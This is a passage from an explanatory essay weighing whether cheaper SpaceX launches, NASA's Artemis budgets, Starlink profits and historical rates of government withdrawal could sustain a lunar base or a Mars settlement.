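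Musk's priorities have also changed. In 2025 he gave even odds that an uncrewed Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, would leave for Mars in 2026. In February 2026 he put the Moon first, with an uncrewed landing planned for March 2027, according to Hi-News.ru's *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. He explained that the Moon is days away, while ships can leave for Mars on an efficient path only once every 26 months. The next chance after 2026 comes in late 2028.

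Elon Musk's ambitions have not shrunk. In July he said SpaceX might take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years (Folk 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). He admitted the number was rather outrageous, since only about a dozen people have ever been on the Moon.

### Cheaper launches and a product that sells

SpaceX first flew its Falcon 9 rocket in 2010, landed a booster in December 2015 and later began reusing boosters. The booster is the large lower stage, which earlier rockets threw away. Falcon 9 made 165 orbital launches in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* (2026).

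Harry Jones of NASA calculated the cost of reaching low orbit in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018). SpaceX lists that paper among the data sources for the prospectus for its share sale, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Launcher | Dollars per kilogram to low orbit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | 54,500 | Jones |
| Average of launches, 1970 to 2000 | 18,500 | Jones |
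| Falcon 9 in 2018 | 2,700 | Jones |
| Falcon 9 in 2026 | 3,250 | Skran |
| Starship, SpaceX's target | about 185 | 99 percent below the 1970 to 2000 average |

The 2026 figure assumes a full rocket. It matches a launch price of about $74 million and a load of 22.8 tonnes, which Falcon 9 can lift only if it discards its booster. If the booster is recovered, the load is nearer 17.5 tonnes and the price about $4,200 per kilogram. Most of the fall in price came with the introduction of Falcon 9. Since 2018 the price has barely changed after inflation, although reuse has made each flight much cheaper for SpaceX. The company kept most of that saving and spent part of it on Starlink, its satellite internet service.

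Starlink had 13.6 million subscribers at the end of September 2026. Its division earned an operating profit of $2.4 billion on sales of $5.2 billion that quarter, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026). *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* (2026) reports from the prospectus that SpaceX spent $3 billion on Starship research in 2025 and $930 million in the first quarter of 2026. The division's third-quarter profit could cover that first-quarter spending about two and a half times. Starlink also depends on Starship, the only rocket that can launch its next generation of satellites efficiently.

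Launch now looks close to self-financing by the test used earlier for chips and solar panels. Customers who want internet access are paying for a rocket that could also go to Mars, but not for what settlers would need there, such as life support that runs for years, power plants on the surface and a way to make fuel from Martian ice and air.

### Where things stood in late 2026

#### Starship

Starship first reached orbit on its fourteenth test flight, on 28 September 2026, and released 26 Starlink satellites (David, *SpaceX Report*, 2026). On the next flight, in November, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage after 22.5 hours in space (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026). The booster ran low on fuel and came down in the Gulf of Mexico. Flight 16 could launch as early as 16 December but may slip into 2027 (TuttoTech, *Starship Flight 16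 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre*, 2026).

Starship burns most of its fuel reaching orbit, so tankers must refill it there before it can go further. SpaceX has moved fuel between two tanks inside one ship but never between ships, which it hopes to try in early 2027. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, said in October that one Moon landing might take about 22 refuelling flights, while Musk said six to eight. *Elon Musk Says Starship Needs Just 6–8 Refueling Launches to Reach Moon* (Thomas) reports that NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, called Musk's figure Starship's "ultimate potential end state". NASA's inspector general has described a mission with more than ten tanker flights, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk drops a Thanksgiving hint about Starship’s biggest test yet* (2026).

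#### NASA and its budget

NASA's Artemis programme sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. NASA (2026) plans to test the landers with a crew in Earth orbit on Artemis III in 2027, and to land people near the south pole on Artemis IV in 2028. SpaceX is building a lander under a contract worth about $4 billion, and Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin is building another under a contract worth about $3.4 billion. NASA will not choose between them until tests show which is ready, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Blue Origin's plan needs only four launches and no refuelling in orbit. With two landers, a failure at one company need not stop the landing, a protection Constellation never had.

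Isaacman says he worries less about whether the landers are ready than about launching a large rocket at least once a year, according to Infobae's *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia* (2026). The first two Artemis flights were more than three years apart. Benkard's evidence on aircraft factories suggests that organisations lose much of their practical skill during gaps like this, so a regular schedule may bring the landing closer even if the missions are modest.

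Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi are less confident than NASA. They gave a NASA landing a 30 percent chance by the end of 2028 and a 42 percent chance by the end of 2029, which implies about a 17 percent chance of a landing in 2029 if NASA misses 2028.

The White House proposed cutting NASA's 2026 budget by about a quarter, to $18.8 billion, but Congress approved about $24.4 billion. Congress had already added nearly $10 billion for human spaceflight over several years. NASA's annual budget is about a third of 1 percent of federal spending, compared with over 4 percent at the height of Apollo. In March 2026 NASA announced a Moon base that would cost roughly $20 billion over seven years. Whether anyone staffs it will depend on NASA's budgets under the next two presidents.

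#### SpaceX's finances

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, seeking about $75 billion, and said the money would help to put people on the Moon and Mars, according to Fortune (2026). DW reports that SpaceX's plan includes the first uncrewed trips to Mars by 2030. In the third quarter, SpaceX had revenue of $14.6 billion and a profit of $4.4 billion. AI produced more than half of the revenue, mostly from renting computing capacity to other developers, and took $16.4 billion of the $19.6 billion in capital spending, Sriram (2026) reports in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Capital spending therefore exceeded revenue. If investors lost interest in AI, SpaceX would lose revenue and access to new money at the same time, and the Mars trips would be easy to postpone.

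#### China

China plans to land people on the Moon by 2030. Jim Bridenstine, a former head of NASA, told the Senate in September 2025 that the United States was very unlikely to return before then, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘Great Work’* (2025). He blamed the complexity of Starship. China and Russia also lead a plan for a lunar research station, and a basic version is due around 2035. China has kept its 2030 date for several years while NASA's has slipped repeatedly, and China's government does not have to win a yearly vote in a divided legislature.

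### Is cheap transport enough?

Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who founded the Mars Society, has argued since 1990 that the cost of going to Mars depends mostly on the plan. In his design, an empty return ship goes first and makes its own fuel from the Martian atmosphere, so the crew does not have to bring that fuel from Earth. NASA later estimated that an enlarged version would cost about $55 billion, roughly a tenth of the price that had ended the 1989 initiative.

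Musk similarly wrote in 2017 that settling Mars required the ticket price to fall to about $200,000, the price of an American house at the time, and that enough people would then want to go and be able to pay. Zubrin argues that a labour shortage would force settlers to invent, and that they could earn a living by licensing their inventions on Earth. This seems the weakest part of the case, because Earth has thousands of times as many engineers, and they don't have to spend time maintaining life support.

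#### What cheaper launches would change

A rough calculation can test the transport argument. The International Space Station receives about 20 tonnes of cargo a year for seven people, or about three tonnes each. A Moon base of 100 people with the same needs would use 300 tonnes a year, which is three Starship landings of 100 tonnes. A cost estimate could assume that each refuelling flight costs as much as the launch it refuels.

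| Price per kilogram to low orbit | Yearly transport bill with 8 refuelling flights per landing | With 22 refuelling flights |
|---|---|---|
| $3,250 | $8.8 billion | $22 billion |
| $185 | $0.5 billion | $1.3 billion |

At today's price, supplying the base would take between a third and nine tenths of NASA's budget. At SpaceX's target price, it would cost less than NASA now spends each year on the space station. So Zubrin and Musk are right that transport costs could decide whether a base is affordable. These figures exclude the cost of the cargo, the crews and any ships that stay on the Moon. Space hardware has often cost more than its launch, and cheaper rockets reduce hardware costs only indirectly, by letting engineers use heavier and simpler equipment.

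#### Biology, law and business

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and her husband Zach, a cartoonist, set out to write a hopeful guide to space settlement but became sceptics. Their book, *A City on Mars* (2023), argues that the hardest problems would remain even if transport were free. Nobody knows whether people can conceive, carry and raise healthy children in low gravity. No one has spent more than about three days on the Moon, and everyone else who has left Earth has lived in weightlessness. Nobody has kept a sealed habitat that recycles everything running for long. The best-known attempt was Biosphere 2 in Arizona, where eight people stayed inside for two years in the early 1990s and managers had to pump in oxygen.

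The Weinersmiths also raise the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries to claim territory in space and makes each government responsible for what its companies do there. They fear that a rush for the best sites could cause conflict on Earth. The treaty probably would not prevent a base. A similar agreement has frozen territorial claims in Antarctica since 1961, and dozens of research stations operate there. The space treaty is a bigger obstacle to investors, who would find it hard to borrow against land that nobody can own.

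Their main economic point is that nobody has found anything on Mars worth the cost of shipping home. They suggest doing decades of research first and then moving a large number of people at once, which they think would be safer than starting with a small outpost. Their advice implies a very late settlement date, since governments would have to fund all that research before any settlement existed.

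In *Five technological achievements! (That we won't see any time soon.)* (Muir, 2025), Doug Muir makes the narrower and more testable claim that nobody will go to Mars and return alive by 2050. His reasons are technical difficulty and cost, and he does not discuss the law. The round trip would take two years or more, compared with three days each way for the Moon. The crew would probably need to use Martian ice, and engineers have hardly begun to practise doing so. The soil contains perchlorates, toxic salts that would get onto suits and equipment. NASA could not find an affordable way to bring back even rock samples.

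A reader replied that the rock mission was expensive partly because NASA demanded extreme reliability and a fully automated meeting in orbit, which a crewed mission would not need. He thought people could go to Mars in about ten years with enough money. Muir answered that the problems were solvable but that work on them had barely started. The reader's ten-year estimate depends on money that Muir does not expect anyone to spend, so the two agree more than they seem to. Muir also thinks people will eventually use Martian ice, so he disputes only the date.

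Observers also disagree about SpaceX's intentions. *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026), on Space.com, quotes Matija Renčelj of the European Space Policy Institute, who sees an "increasingly market-first rather than vision-first outlook". He attributes the company's turn to the Moon to Washington's priorities and the need to reassure shareholders. Joseph Gonzalez, an aerospace professor who worked on Artemis, thinks SpaceX still wants to go to Mars and is using the Moon for practice. Under either reading, SpaceX would build the same ships for the next few years. The readings differ on who would pay for a Mars mission once those ships have met the needs of the satellite business and the Moon contracts.

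### Who would keep a base supplied

Tyson argues that people have only ever funded projects on this scale for three reasons: war, greed and the glory of kings or gods. CERN's particle collider is a smaller exception, but the list is still useful for judging whether a settlement plan could get funding. Profit now motivates spending on launches, and rivalry motivates spending on Artemis. Skran, who would like to see a settlement, similarly expects nobody to go to Mars until industry has developed the space around the Moon, a major political power decides to go, or a billionaire stays interested long enough.

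Rivalry is an unreliable source of funding for a base if the aim is to land first, since Apollo lost its purpose once the United States had won. NASA now describes its goal as an "enduring human presence", and Isaacman justifies the urgency by pointing to competitors who also want a permanent presence. Competition to maintain a presence has no set end, so it could keep both governments paying for longer. It could also stop abruptly if either government decided that the base was not worth having.

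A lasting need would be a better basis for continued funding. Governments have supplied research stations in Antarctica for decades, partly for science and partly to keep a say in the continent's future. People have lived at the American station at the South Pole since 1956, though it has no prospect of producing all its own food. A lunar base might survive in the same way, as a modest outpost whose cost few politicians notice. But it would not grow into a settlement, because those purposes don't require a large population.

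SpaceX's investors have little power to stop Musk from spending on Mars, because he controls the shareholder vote. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* (2026), warns that Starlink's profits "may be squandered on sending people to Mars". That spending would make a Mars landing more likely. Fortune reports that Musk will receive a billion extra shares if SpaceX reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and a permanent Mars colony has a million inhabitants.

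This arrangement is vulnerable because it depends on one man. Musk is 55, and he estimates that the city will take 40 to 100 years to become self-sustaining, so he would be at least 95 by then. A successor might have different plans, and outside shareholders could then get what they want.

#### The chance that support lasts

The record of space stations gives a rough yearly rate at which governments withdraw support. Crews used the American station Skylab for part of a year in 1973 and 1974. The Soviet Union and then Russia ran the Salyut and Mir stations over about 30 years, the International Space Station has had crews for 26, and China's station has had them for about five, which adds up to about 62 years of support. The United States abandoned Skylab, and Russia gave up Mir in 2001 because it could not afford two stations. If Mir counts as a handover to the International Space Station,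 there was one withdrawal in 62 years, or about 1.6 percent a year. If it counts as a withdrawal, the rate is about 3 percent.

The table is based on ten years of support for a visit, 40 for a base (ten to build it and 30 to run it), and 100 for a settlement. It also uses the 5 percent rate from earlier examples.

| Hazard rate | Support lasts long enough for a visit | For a base | For a settlement |
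|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 86% | 55% | 22% |
| 3% | 74% | 30% | 5% |
| 5% | 60% | 13% | Under 1% |

These are only the chances that somebody keeps paying, and they don't account for engineering or medical problems. A withdrawal of support also does more damage here than in the earlier example, where a technology kept improving slowly without support, because people on a base that loses its supply ships have to leave or die. If each withdrawal emptied the settlement and a new attempt began from nothing the next year, getting 100 unbroken years of support would take an average of about 235 years at the lowest rate and about 670 years at 3 percent. These estimates are too pessimistic to the extent that buildings, equipment and knowledge survive for the next attempt.

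The true rate could be lower. Adding the South Pole station's 70 years to the record would halve both estimates, though selecting a known success to add makes the risk look too small. Hughes's idea of momentum also applies, because a government would find it much harder to stop supplying 5,000 residents than to bring home a crew of four. Falling prices would also make a settlement easier to keep funding.

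A missed delivery would also be a greater risk on Mars than on the Moon. A lunar base could receive another within weeks, but ships leave for Mars only every 26 months, so a base there that missed one set of deliveries would have to last 52 months on the supplies it had. To be safe, it would need to store more than four years of food and spare parts from the beginning, and its funders would have to pay for them before the base had produced anything.
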